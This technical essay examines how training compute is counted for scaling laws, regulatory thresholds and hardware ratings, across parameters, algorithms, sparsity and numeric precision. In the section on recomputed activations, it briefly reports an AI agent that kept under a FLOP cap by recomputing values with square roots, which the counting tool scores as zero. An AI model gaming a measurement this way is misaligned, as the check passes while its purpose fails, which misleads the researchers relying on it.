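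The change from 0.835 to 0.706 came from counting the same kind of training run differently. Leaving out the output matrix divides the smallest model's size and compute by 15.6, but the largest model's by only 1.09. On a logarithmic plot, this moves the small models much further down and to the left than the large ones, so the line through them becomes steeper.

The other changes concern training. Warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model, more than some of the small models should have trained on in total. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, and the exponent fell to 0.602.

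Decaying the learning rate on a schedule matched to each budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, lowered the exponent only to 0.571. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size instead, without decaying the learning rate, lowered it to 0.497.

Counting the output matrix accounts for 38% of the total drop in the exponent on RefinedWeb and 48% on OpenWebText2, making it the largest single cause on both datasets. Adding the attention term to the count changed none of the later exponents by more than 0.02.

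Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting, since their simulation reproduces Kaplan's exponent without any change to training. Part of the difference is that their target was 0.73, which Kaplan obtained by correcting an unadjusted exponent of 0.88 for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they used their tuned settings but restored both the long warmup and the omission of the output matrix from the count. If the warmup contributes to the 0.73, counting alone should have produced a lower exponent, so the simulation's close match is probably partly luck. Counting probably explains about half of the dispute, and more if the study includes very small models.

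The output matrix is negligible in the large models that developers were planning. The error came from the small models used to make the predictions, and extrapolation made it larger. At Chinchilla's budget, the first two rows of the table differ by nearly a factor of four.

A smooth fit wouldn't have revealed the problem. Porian and colleagues plotted the best loss at each compute budget and found that the curve from Kaplan's method almost matched the one from their fully corrected method. The long warmup and large batches made the loss look too high, leaving the output matrix out of the count made the compute look too low, and these errors offset each other.

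### What later studies count

Pearce and Song recommend that researchers report total parameters and total compute. This gives nearly the right operation count for a model with weight tying, but for a model with a separate input table it includes up to $6dv$ operations per token that the chips never perform. They argue for including embeddings because the tables hold meaningful information about language, which is a reason to count them in the model's size but not in its arithmetic. In a law like $N \propto C^a$, $N$ is both the size that the law predicts and a factor in $C = 6ND$.

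The Chinese AI company DeepSeek compared several definitions of $N$ for its scaling laws. According to Porian and colleagues, the definition that best predicted the loss of large models included attention but left out the output matrix. So the definition that counts operations most accurately doesn't necessarily predict loss best.

Pearce and Song list the 2024 scaling study for the MiniCPM models among those that use non-embedding parameters, as Kaplan did. Porian and colleagues say the same study counts parameters as they do, with the output matrix included. Both descriptions could be right, because "non-embedding" might or might not exclude the output matrix.

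Recent studies still count operations differently. *ÜberWeb* applies 6ND to published models, while *Distillation Scaling Laws* also counts attention. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) wrote a formula for their own architecture and included the output layers and attention in it.

*ScAn-Bench* (Sermaxhaj, Alipour and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for predicting the best model at 20 times the compute of the largest run available to the method. The Chinchilla method based on the loss formula above, which relies on $C = 6ND$, predicted the best size well for language models but failed for OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. OpenCLIP models have one network for images and another for text, so no parameter processes every token and there is no single $N$ to multiply by $D$. A power law fitted directly to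 compute and model size worked for both kinds of model.

The researchers blame the 6ND assumption, which they kept on purpose to test the method as published. They also found that the constants in the loss formula are hard to determine precisely from limited data, which may have contributed.

### Active parameters and reused parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of each layer with many alternative versions, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks a few experts, and only those take part in the forward and backward passes. The parameters that a token uses are called the model's active parameters.

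Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters. One billion are in attention and other parts that every token uses, and the other 29 billion form 29 experts of one billion each, counted across all layers. If the router picks two experts per token, the model has 3 billion active parameters. If the developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens, the two versions of the rule give:

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{24} \qquad\qquad 6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{23}$$

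The second figure is close to the arithmetic that training requires, apart from the attention term. The first is ten times too high. Doubling the number of experts to 58 while still using two per token would nearly double the count from total parameters, but the arithmetic would increase only slightly, because of the larger router.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so its total and active parameter counts are the same apart from the input table, and the ratio between them is 1. The ratio is 10 for the example above, and for other mixture-of-experts models it depends on how many experts the developer chose. Total and active parameters therefore fail the constant-ratio test across architectures. A comparison based on total parameters would make mixture-of-experts models look wasteful, because a model like the one above would appear to have used ten times the compute it did.

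Total parameters may still affect the model's quality, because the router sends different tokens to different experts and all of them can learn. A scaling law for these models could reasonably use total parameters to measure size and active parameters to calculate compute.

A model can also use a parameter more than once per token, in which case 6ND undercounts the operations. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, gave AI agents a small language-model training program and asked them to reduce one resource at a time, such as parameters or operations per token, while keeping the model's quality above a threshold. When the target was parameters, the agents found a design that stores a single transformer layer and applies it eight times. Each weight in that layer takes part in eight multiplications per token in the forward pass, so training takes 48 operations per weight per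 token instead of six.

The number of operations per parameter varied in one sequence of searches. The original program had 50.3 million parameters and performed 239 million operations per token, or 4.8 per parameter. This is below the six in 6ND, probably because many of the parameters are in lookup tables. A search for fewer parameters produced a program with 14.1 million parameters and 114 million operations per token, or 8.1 per parameter. A second search, for fewer operations, started from that program and reduced operations to 75 million per token without changing the number of parameters. For the same number of training tokens, 6ND gives the same count for the last two programs, though the final one needs a third less arithmetic.

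### Multiply-accumulates and small omissions

Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two is harmless unless a comparison mixes the two conventions. If a dataset lists multiply-accumulates for small runs and full operation counts for large ones, it overstates the compute of the large runs twofold relative to the small ones, and the fitted exponent for how the best model size grows with compute comes out too low.

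Mixing conventions also distorts calculated utilization. If a developer counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation in the model while the chip's peak rate counts it as two, a run that achieved 40% of the peak will appear to have achieved 20%.

Dividing a published count by the product of parameters and tokens often shows which convention it uses. For GPT-3, the result is almost exactly 6. For a dense model with a short context, a result near 3 suggests that the count is in multiply-accumulates.

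Most counts leave out normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the model to keep them in a stable range. Normalizing $d$ numbers takes about $4d$ operations and a layer typically does it twice, so normalization adds about $8d$ operations per token to a layer's forward pass, compared with $24d^2$ for the weights. The ratio is $1/(3d)$, or 0.35% at a width of 96 and less than 0.01% at 4,096. It falls as models get wider, but the change is too small to affect a fitted exponent.

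Common optimizers also add a negligible number of operations, because they run once per batch, not once per token. But some newer ones, such as Muon, multiply whole weight matrices together. Multiplying two $d \times d$ matrices takes $2d^3$ operations, or $2d$ for each weight. At a width of 4,096, fifteen such products per update would take about 123,000 operations per weight. That adds 2% to the usual six operations per weight per token with a million tokens in each batch, and 64% with 32,000 tokens.

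### When a counting tool misses an operation

Many researchers use a program that tallies the operations as a model runs, rather than calculating the total from a formula. Chen and colleagues describe their own program, which detects the operations the model executes and looks up a counting formula for each type. It has formulas for matrix products, convolutions and attention, in both the forward and backward passes. Normalization, elementwise arithmetic and anything else without a formula add nothing to the total, and neither does the optimizer.

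The count therefore depends on which formulas the tool includes. Hog and colleagues trained more than 6,000 small models in a study of tabular foundation models, which are networks that learn to fill in missing labels in tables of data. They estimated compute with a tool called calflops, then found that it had omitted the attention products. They wrote a formula for these and recalculated the compute of the affected runs.

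In these models, each cell of a table attends to the other cells in its row and to the labelled rows in its column, so the number of attention operations depends on the size of the table. According to the study's formula, for a model 64 numbers wide working on tables of 5 columns and 100 rows, half of them labelled, the attention products add about 11% to the other operations in a layer. For a model 8 wide on tables of 17 columns and 1,200 rows, they take about ten times as many operations as everything else in the layer. Both cases are within the study's ranges of width and table size.

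The omission was especially damaging because one of the study's main results is that tables should get bigger as compute grows. A tool that missed the attention products would have greatly undercounted the operations that bigger tables require.

Recounting also meant that many evaluations no longer fell at the fixed compute budgets the researchers had scheduled. They moved all the runs onto a common grid of budgets, interpolating between neighbouring evaluations where necessary and dropping points that had no close neighbours.

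The table applies the constant-ratio test to each choice.

| Counting choice | Typical size of the difference | Constant-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix in or out of N | 15.6 times at 5 million parameters, 1.09 at 900 million, about 1.004 at GPT-3's size | Fails with scale; negligible for large models |
| Separate input table in or out of N | 1.9 times at 5 million parameters, 1.08 at 900 million | Fails with scale; negligible for large models |
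| Total or active parameters | 1 for a dense model, 10 for a 30-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active | Fails with architecture |
| Reused weights counted once or at each use | Up to 8 times for a layer applied eight times | Fails with architecture |
| Multiply-accumulate as one or two | 2 times | Passes if everyone uses the same convention |
| Normalization left out | 0.35% at a width of 96, under 0.01% at 4,096 | Passes within any reasonable tolerance |
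| Optimizer left out | Under 0.1% for common optimizers; possibly 2% to 64% for one that multiplies matrices | Passes for common optimizers and large batches |
| Attention products missed by a tool, in tabular models | From 11% to about ten times the rest of the layer | Fails with model width and table size |

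## Whether the count belongs to the model, the algorithm or the machine

The 6ND rule and its variants assume that multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix takes about $2mkn$ operations. This is true of the row-by-column method that students learn, but other methods produce the same matrix with fewer operations. Real training runs also repeat some operations and perform others that have no effect on the result. So it isn't obvious what an operation count describes. It could be:

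- The function, meaning the relation between inputs and outputs, however a computer works it out. Its count would be the smallest number of operations that any method needs.
- The algorithm, meaning a particular series of steps. Its count is the number of additions and multiplications in those steps.
- The events on the chip. Their count includes every operation that the circuits perform, even repeated and useless ones.

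The executed count measures events on the chip. The model count is harder to assign to the model, the algorithm or the machine, because it depends on which matrix multiplication method we assume.

### Seven products instead of eight

To multiply two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, we can split each into four blocks of width $n/2$. The row-by-column method then needs two block products for each of the four blocks of the result, or eight in total. The top-left block, for example, is $A_{11}B_{11} + A_{12}B_{21}$.

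Volker Strassen published a method that needs only seven in 1969, a date given in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It adds and subtracts blocks before multiplying them:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_1 &= (A_{11}+A_{22})(B_{11}+B_{22}) & M_5 &= (A_{11}+A_{12})\,B_{22}\\
M_2 &= (A_{21}+A_{22})\,B_{11} & M_6 &= (A_{21}-A_{11})(B_{11}+B_{12})\\
M_3 &= A_{11}\,(B_{12}-B_{22}) & M_7 &= (A_{12}-A_{22})(B_{21}+B_{22})\\
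M_4 &= A_{22}\,(B_{21}-B_{11}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

The four blocks of the result are sums of these products:

$$\begin{aligned}
C_{11} &= M_1+M_4-M_5+M_7 & C_{12} &= M_3+M_5\\
C_{21} &= M_2+M_4 & C_{22} &= M_1-M_2+M_3+M_6
\end{aligned}$$

For the matrices with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), (7, 8), Strassen's seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30, and the top-left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19. The row-by-column method also gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

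For a 2 × 2 matrix of single numbers, Strassen's method takes 7 multiplications and 18 additions, which is more operations in total than the 8 and 4 of the row-by-column method. It saves operations when the entries are large blocks, because adding two large blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them. At $n = 4096$, the row-by-column method takes 1.374 × 10¹¹ operations. Strassen's seven block products take 1.203 × 10¹¹, and the 18 block additions add less than 0.1% to that, so Strassen's method saves 12.4%.

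The same method works on the seven smaller products, and each further level removes almost an eighth of the remaining operations. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) mentions a GPU implementation that uses four levels in FP64. On large enough matrices, four levels would remove about 41% of the operations.

Researchers are still finding methods that need fewer operations. For matrices split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, the row-by-column method needs 64 block products, two levels of Strassen need 49, and the newest methods 48. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice*, kept the 48 products but cut the additions around them. Applied recursively down to single numbers, the method takes about $\lambda n^{2.79}$ operations, and they reduced $\lambda$ from 10.84 to 5.67. At $n = 4096$,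 ignoring smaller terms, the old version takes 1.33 × 10¹¹ operations, only 3.5% fewer than the row-by-column method, and the new version takes 6.9 × 10¹⁰, about half as many.

If the operation count belonged to the function, it would have to be the smallest count that any method can reach, which is unknown. For multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, the smallest count grows roughly as some power of $n$. That power is at least 2, because any method has to read all the entries, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowers the best known upper limit on it to 2.371177.

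We would also have to define the function as the whole mapping from the starting weights and training data to the final weights. If it were only "produce these weights", the least count would be zero, because a computer can copy a finished file without any arithmetic. We know even less about how few operations the whole mapping requires.

### Two laboratories, one set of weights

Suppose two laboratories train the same model on the same tokens, in the same order and from the same starting weights. Laboratory A multiplies matrices row by column and performs 10²⁴ operations. Laboratory B uses one level of Strassen's algorithm in every matrix product and performs about 8.75 × 10²³. In exact arithmetic, both finish with identical weights.

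In floating-point arithmetic the weights would differ slightly, because Strassen's method rounds at different points. This doesn't seem like a good reason to say that the laboratories did different amounts of computation, since the result of the row-by-column method also changes slightly when a chip adds the same products in a different order.

A law with a threshold of 9 × 10²³ executed operations would cover laboratory A and exempt laboratory B, though their models can do the same things. That is the wrong result if the threshold is meant to identify capable models. But 8.75 × 10²³ is the right figure for B if we want to know how much arithmetic the chips did, for example to estimate their electricity use.

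Laboratory B could also use the operations it saves for more training. With 10²⁴ executed operations, it could process 14% more tokens than A. If loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.178}$, as in Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, the extra training lowers that part of B's loss by about 2.3%. A scaling law fitted to A's executed counts would then slightly overestimate the loss of B's model.

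If B used as many levels as its matrices allowed, the ratio between the two laboratories' counts would change with scale. Each doubling of matrix width allows one more level, which multiplies the ratio by about 7/8. At ten times the width, the ratio would be about 36% lower, so the two counts would give different scaling-law exponents.

The model count is 10²⁴ for both laboratories, because the formula assumes the row-by-column method whichever method each laboratory ran. The model count therefore describes a fixed reference algorithm. This makes it a reasonable basis for predicting what a model can do, since laboratories that train the same model on the same data get the same number.

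*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention to measure speed. The software chooses between the row-by-column method and several Strassen-type methods, and its reported "effective" rate is $2mkn$ divided by the running time. This rate can exceed the chip's peak because it includes multiplications that the chip never performed. A chip running one level of Strassen at its full peak rate would appear to run at up to 8/7 of that peak.

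Across 960 matrix shapes from three AI models, the software was on average 11.8% faster than the best standard library on NVIDIA's A100 in FP32, and 7.6% faster on the H20 in FP8. It processed prompts 11 to 18% faster when running whole models. Strassen-type methods write extra intermediate blocks to memory, so the software uses them only when it predicts that the saved arithmetic outweighs the extra memory traffic.

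Fast multiplication currently changes the executed count by perhaps 10 or 20%, and not at all in training runs that rely on standard libraries, which use the row-by-column method. The example of laboratories A and B is useful mainly because it shows that we need to say what the count is for.

### Recomputed activations

Strassen's method lowers the executed count below the model count. Recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, raises it.

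The backward pass reuses each layer's inputs, so the computer has to store them. For GPT-3's 96 layers and a batch of 32,000 tokens, storing one array of inputs per layer in a 16-bit format takes about 75 gigabytes. In practice, each layer needs several such arrays.

A developer can store the input of only every eighth layer. When the backward pass reaches a group of eight layers, the computer runs the group forward again from its stored input and discards the results after use. It therefore holds about 12 stored inputs and the results of eight layers at a time, instead of the results of all 96. The recomputation adds nearly a second forward pass, which raises the operation count from $6ND$ to almost $8ND$.

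The repeated operations produce numbers the computer already had, so they change neither the weights nor the model count. If laboratory B recomputes everything and also uses Strassen, it performs $0.875 \times 8ND = 7ND$ operations, more than laboratory A, and still gets the same model.

How much a developer recomputes depends on how much memory the chips have, so the ratio of executed to model count can be anywhere from 1 to 4/3 for the same model on different hardware. If small runs fit in memory and large ones don't, the ratio also rises with scale. A full rise from 1 to 4/3 over a range of 10⁴ in compute would lower an exponent of 0.5 to about 0.485.

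Chen and colleagues write that fewer FLOP reduce computation "independently of hardware and implementation speed". But their tool counts the operations the program executes. In the task of reducing peak memory, they also cap the program at 239.1 million FLOP per token, so an agent that saved memory by recomputing matrix products would have to stay under that cap.

One agent got around this in a program that squared certain activations and kept the unsquared values for the backward pass. The agent's version kept only the squares and recovered the unsquared values by taking square roots. Like recomputation, this replaces stored data with extra arithmetic, but the tool counts square roots as zero operations.

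### Multiplying by zero

Dynamic sparse training keeps only a fraction of a network's weights active, sets the rest to zero, and changes which weights are active during training. The software usually stores the zeros in full-size matrices, and ordinary multiplication code multiplies by them like any other number.

*BARTER* (Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with its own method, which removes inactive parts and trains on physically smaller matrices. The table shows the results for a small image classifier with 3.8 million parameters and 10% of its prunable weights active. RigL is a widely used method that leaves the zeros in place.

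| Method | Counted FLOP per image | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights active | 7.09 × 10⁹ | 68.5 | 73.5% |
| RigL, 10% active | 7.09 × 10⁹ | 69.0 | 67.0% |
| BARTER, 10% active | 0.75 × 10⁹ | 11.9 | 66.1% |

Sui and colleagues count multiplications by zero, so RigL's inactive weights don't lower its count. That seems fair on this hardware and software, because RigL took as long as the full network. But code written for sparse matrices can skip the zeros, and the same RigL network would then need far fewer operations.

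The choice affects one of the main results. Sui and colleagues fine-tuned a second image model, giving every method the same budget of 15.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. RigL used it up in 100 epochs and reached 63.2% accuracy, while BARTER could train for 906 epochs and reached 65.7%. If we skip RigL's zeros, its 100 epochs cost roughly 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the usual layer formulas, which is more than a tenth of the budget because the products between tokens in attention remain. By that count, BARTER used over five times as much compute as RigL, so its better accuracy is not a result at equal compute.

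Neither rule predicts running time well. When Sui and colleagues trained that second model from scratch, BARTER's count was 8.8 times lower than RigL's, but its epochs were only 1.7 times faster.

Masked attention raises the same problem. Simple software computes the masked half of the attention scores, gives them zero weight, and then multiplies the later tokens' value vectors by zero. The model's output doesn't depend on this work, and better software skips it.

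### Peak rates that include skipped work

Chip makers face the same choice when they rate their hardware. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the weights follow a fixed pattern, usually two zeros in every four consecutive weights. The chip then does half the multiplications and finishes in half the time. Its maker can count only the multiplications the chip performs (the "dense" rating) or also count the ones it skips (the "sparse" rating).

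Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* explains that, with this pattern, a chip with a dense rating of 50 trillion operations per second has a sparse rating of 100 trillion. The chipmaker says it usually quotes dense ratings, which gives it an interest in discrediting sparse ones, but it is right that the hardware does not multiply any faster.

A sparse rating can double a capacity count. In the earlier example of 256 chips running for a day, the dense peak gave 6.6 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² operations. Using the sparse rating from the specification sheet would give 1.3 to 2.2 × 10²², even if the run had no sparse weights.

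NVIDIA gives two peak rates for its Rubin chip, both in the NVFP4 format, of 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for inference and 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for training. It links the inference rate to adaptive compression. If compression lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic, the higher rate includes operations that the chip doesn't perform, as a sparse rating does. A capacity count for a training run should use the training rate, since using the inference rate would make the count 43% higher.

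### What complexity theory keeps constant

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, has long needed to compare algorithms independently of any one machine. It usually does so by giving up precision, describing how an algorithm's number of steps grows with the input size $n$ and ignoring constant factors. For example, row-by-column matrix multiplication takes on the order of $n^3$ steps whether we count a multiply-accumulate as one operation or two.

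Even this much invariance holds only between similar machines. A Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with a single tape needs on the order of $n^2$ steps to check whether a string of $n$ letters reads the same backwards, because it has to keep moving between the two ends. With a second tape it can copy the string and needs only on the order of $n$ steps. In general, any reasonable machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial increase in steps, so $T$ steps on one might become $T^2$ or $T^3$ on another.

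Constant factors mean even less for Turing machines. By the linear speedup theorem, we can replace almost any Turing machine with one that packs more symbols into each tape cell and does the same job in half the steps, or a thousandth of them. A step count therefore has a fixed meaning only once we specify what a step may do.

The theory also separates arithmetic complexity, which counts operations on numbers, from bit complexity, which counts operations on the bits that represent them. The two counts can differ greatly. Starting with 2 and squaring it 30 times takes 30 arithmetic operations, but the exact result has more than a billion bits. Rounding every floating-point result to a fixed width limits the gap within any one format. But an FP32 multiplication and an NVFP4 multiplication each count as one arithmetic operation, though the FP32 multiplication handles eight times as many bits.

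This kind of invariance is much too weak for a legal threshold. If two machines' counts agree only to within a factor of 10, a run of 10²⁵ operations on one could take anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ on the other, which could put it on either side of a threshold near 10²⁵. If the counts agreed only up to a quadratic polynomial, the second could be as high as 10⁵⁰.

Agreement "up to a constant factor", in the theorists' sense, is also too weak for the constants in a scaling law. Two counts can agree in this sense and still fail the constant-ratio test, because their ratio only has to stay within fixed limits and can drift inside them. This drift affects the exponent when researchers fit a law over a few orders of magnitude, though it wouldn't over an infinite range.

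Claims about growth depend less on how operations are counted. With full attention, doubling the length of every training sequence doubles the operations that involve weights and quadruples the attention operations, whether or not we count the masked half. Counting choices also matter little to the historical trend, because training a frontier model now takes over a million times more FLOP than training the original Transformer did. An estimate could count a multiply-accumulate as one operation, leave out recomputation, ignore a level of Strassen and use a sparse rating. Even if all four errors pushed in the same direction, they would change the estimate by a factor of about six.

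## What an operation costs at different precisions

All the counts so far treat an addition or a multiplication as one operation, whether its inputs have 32 bits or 4. This convention goes back at least to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which analyzed the largest training runs since 2012. OpenAI acknowledged that counting operations "regardless of numerical precision" made "FLOP" a slight misnomer.

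OpenAI didn't explain why it ignored precision. Its analysis aimed only to be correct within a factor of 2 or 3, and compute had grown 300,000-fold over the period, so a correction for number format would hardly have shown on the graph. OpenAI also wanted the number most likely to correlate with how powerful models are, which isn't necessarily a measure of the hardware resources used.

OpenAI reported compute in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations) and compared this unit to the kilowatt-hour. The comparison only partly works, because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any appliance, while the energy and chip time needed for 10²⁰ operations depend heavily on their number format.

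### Why narrow multiplications are cheaper

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip combines their signs, adds their exponents, multiplies their mantissas (including the unstored leading 1) and rounds the result. In wide formats, most of the circuitry is for multiplying the mantissas.

The chip multiplies the significands by long multiplication. For 13 × 5, or 1101 × 101 in binary, it multiplies each of the four bits of the first number by each of the three bits of the second, then adds the three shifted rows to get 1000001, or 65. Multiplying two $p$-bit numbers takes $p^2$ one-bit products and roughly as many small adders to sum the rows. An FP32 multiplication therefore has 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, while BF16 has 64, FP8 (E4M3) has 16 and NVFP4 has 4.

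Adding two numbers takes only one pass along their bits, so an adder grows in proportion to $p$. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) gives formulas for the number of logic gates in each circuit. By these formulas, going from BF16's 7 mantissa bits to FP32's 23 increases the mantissa multiplier from about 690 gates to 5,130 (a factor of 7.4) and the mantissa adder from 52 gates to 164 (a factor of 3.2).

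Integers have no exponents, so the gate count of an integer multiplier is closer to proportional to the square of its input width. In *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026), doubling the width of an integer unit's inputs from 4 to 8 bits increased its gate count by a factor of 5.2.

A floating-point multiplier's area shrinks more slowly than the square of its mantissa width because the multiplier also has to handle exponents and rounding. *Jack Unit* (Noh, Kim et al., 2025) reports that the mantissa circuit occupies 73.3% of the area of a BF16 multiplier but only 53.8% of an FP8 one. If that circuit is four times smaller in FP8, these shares imply that the whole multiplier is only about 2.9 times smaller.

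*Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) estimates that a multiplication takes about 584 gate operations in FP16 and 325 in FP8 (E4M3), a ratio of only 1.8. The true ratio is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the number of full adders in the multiplier grows linearly with the number of mantissa bits, while in long multiplication it grows with the square.

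### Energy per operation

The most cited energy figures come from *Computing's Energy Problem* (Horowitz, 2014) and are for chips made with a 45-nanometre process. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) updates them for a 7-nanometre process. The table gives both sets of figures in picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) per operation.

| Operation | 45 nm | 7 nm |
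|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| BF16 addition | – | 0.11 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 1.48 |
| BF16 multiplication | – | 0.21 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 |

In the 45 nm column, integers that are four times as wide take 15.5 times as much energy to multiply and 3.3 times as much to add. These ratios are close to the 16 and 4 expected if multiplication energy grows with the square of the width and addition energy grows linearly. The floating-point ratios are lower than the square would predict. At 7 nm, an FP32 multiplication takes 6.2 times as much energy as a BF16 one but involves 9 times as many one-bit products.

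The ratios also change as manufacturing improves. Between the two processes, the energy per multiplication fell by a factor of 3.2 for FP16 and 2.8 for FP32, so the ratio of FP32 to FP16 energy rose from 3.4 to 3.9.

These figures are for individual circuits. *FPnew* (2020) reports measurements of a complete floating-point unit manufactured at 22 nm. When the unit processed several numbers at once, it used 5.01 picojoules per operation in FP32, 1.72 in a format with the same layout as BF16, and 0.80 in FP8. Energy per operation therefore fell 2.9-fold from FP32 to the 16-bit format and 2.2-fold from that format to FP8.

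Lowering precision reduces the energy of a whole processor by a smaller proportion than the energy of its arithmetic. When the same unit processed one number at a time, an FP8 operation took 10.5 times less energy than an FP64 one, but the energy of the whole processor core fell by only 38%, because fetching instructions and data takes about the same energy in either format. AI chips spread this overhead over many operations, but it remains large. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts NVIDIA's H100 at about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or 0.7 picojoules per FLOP. One BF16 multiplication and one FP32 addition at 7 nm average 0.3 picojoules per operation, so more than half of the H100's energy is used outside arithmetic, mostly to move data.

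Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, advises designers to use smaller numbers because moving them takes fewer resources, and the resources needed for arithmetic fall with the square of the number's width. Halving the width should therefore make arithmetic four times as efficient, but the NVIDIA test chip whose results he presents gained much less. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit integers raised its operations per joule 2.3 times, from 39.1 to 91.1 trillion, and its peak rate per square millimetre 2.0 times, from 11.7 to 23.3 trillion operations per second. In both modes, the chip reads 256 bits of each input at a time, enough for 32 8-bit numbers or 64 4-bit numbers. It also adds up the products in 24 bits in both modes, so the accumulator doesn't need fewer resources.

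### What an "FP8 operation" contains

As with NVFP4, a chip adds FP8 products in a wider format than the inputs, because the running sum needs more bits. FP8 (E4M3) can represent 16 and 18 but not 17, and 16 + 1 rounds back to 16. If a chip kept a running sum of a thousand ones in this format, the sum would stop at 16.

In *ML*, a talk on computer arithmetic, Jouppi (2024) says that each multiplier in Google's AI chips, the TPUs, takes two BF16 numbers and keeps the full 24-bit product, and that the chip adds the products in FP32. According to Jouppi, this gave the same results as Google's earlier software, which stored numbers in 16 bits but calculated in FP32.

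The FPnew paper simulates different ways of multiplying pairs of FP16 numbers and summing the products. Keeping the sum in FP16 gave 9 correct bits. Using an instruction that multiplies in FP16 and adds in FP32 gave 22 correct bits, with the same number of instructions and the same total energy.

If a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, half of the "FP8 FLOP" in a training run are additions in a wider format, which can take more energy and more gates than the multiplications. With the 7 nm figures above, a BF16 multiplication followed by an FP32 addition takes 0.59 picojoules, and the addition uses 64% of that. The imbalance is larger for narrower inputs. *Accurate Neural Training with 4-bit Matrix Multiplications at Standard Formats* (2021) estimates 264 gates for its narrow multiplier block, 731 for an FP16 accumulator and 2,453 for an FP32 one. With an FP32 accumulator, removing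 the multiplier would save only about 10% of the gates.

The name FP8 doesn't specify the width of the accumulator. According to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100, can accumulate in FP16 or FP32. With a 16-bit accumulator, an FP8 unit needs 53% more gates than an 8-bit integer unit, and with a 32-bit accumulator it needs 183% more. Two FP8 operations can therefore differ almost twofold in gate count.

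Designers reduce the number of accumulator gates per product by adding several products together before they reach the accumulator. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) models such a unit, with an FP32 accumulator to stop errors from growing. If 16 products shared the 2,453-gate accumulator, it would add about 153 gates per product, plus the gates for the first round of additions.

Near 1, neighbouring FP8 (E4M3) numbers are 0.125 apart, so adding an update of 0.001 to an FP8 weight of 1 would change nothing, however often training repeated it. Developers therefore usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, apply the updates to that, and round it to FP8 for the next forward and backward pass. After 100 updates of 0.001 in the same direction, the master copy is 1.1 and the FP8 copy is 1.125. The FP32 updates barely affect the operation count, but training in FP8 depends on them.

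### Peak rates

A chip's peak rate in a format is the most arithmetic it can do per second in that format. The table compares one Rubin chip's peak rates with what they would be if they were inversely proportional to the total number of bits, or to the square of the mantissa width, including the leading 1. All values are relative to BF16. Most of the rates come from NVIDIA, and the matrix rates for FP32 and FP64 come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. TF32 is an NVIDIA format with 8 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits.

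| Format | Peak (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Relative to BF16 | Expected from total bits | Expected from mantissa squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 (training) | 35 | 8.8 | 4 | 16 |
| FP8 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 2 | 4 |
| BF16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TF32 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| FP32, matrix products | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| FP64, matrix products | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Rubin's rate rises roughly with the inverse square of the mantissa width from FP32 to FP8, but only doubles from FP8 to NVFP4, in line with the halving of total bits.

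The design by Noh and colleagues shows where both patterns come from. It combines four 4-bit multipliers into an 8-bit one, so the same circuit can perform one BF16 multiplication or four FP8 multiplications. The four FP8 multiplications need eight 8-bit inputs, twice as many bits as the two BF16 inputs. A chip gets four times the rate if it can deliver the extra data, and only twice the rate otherwise.

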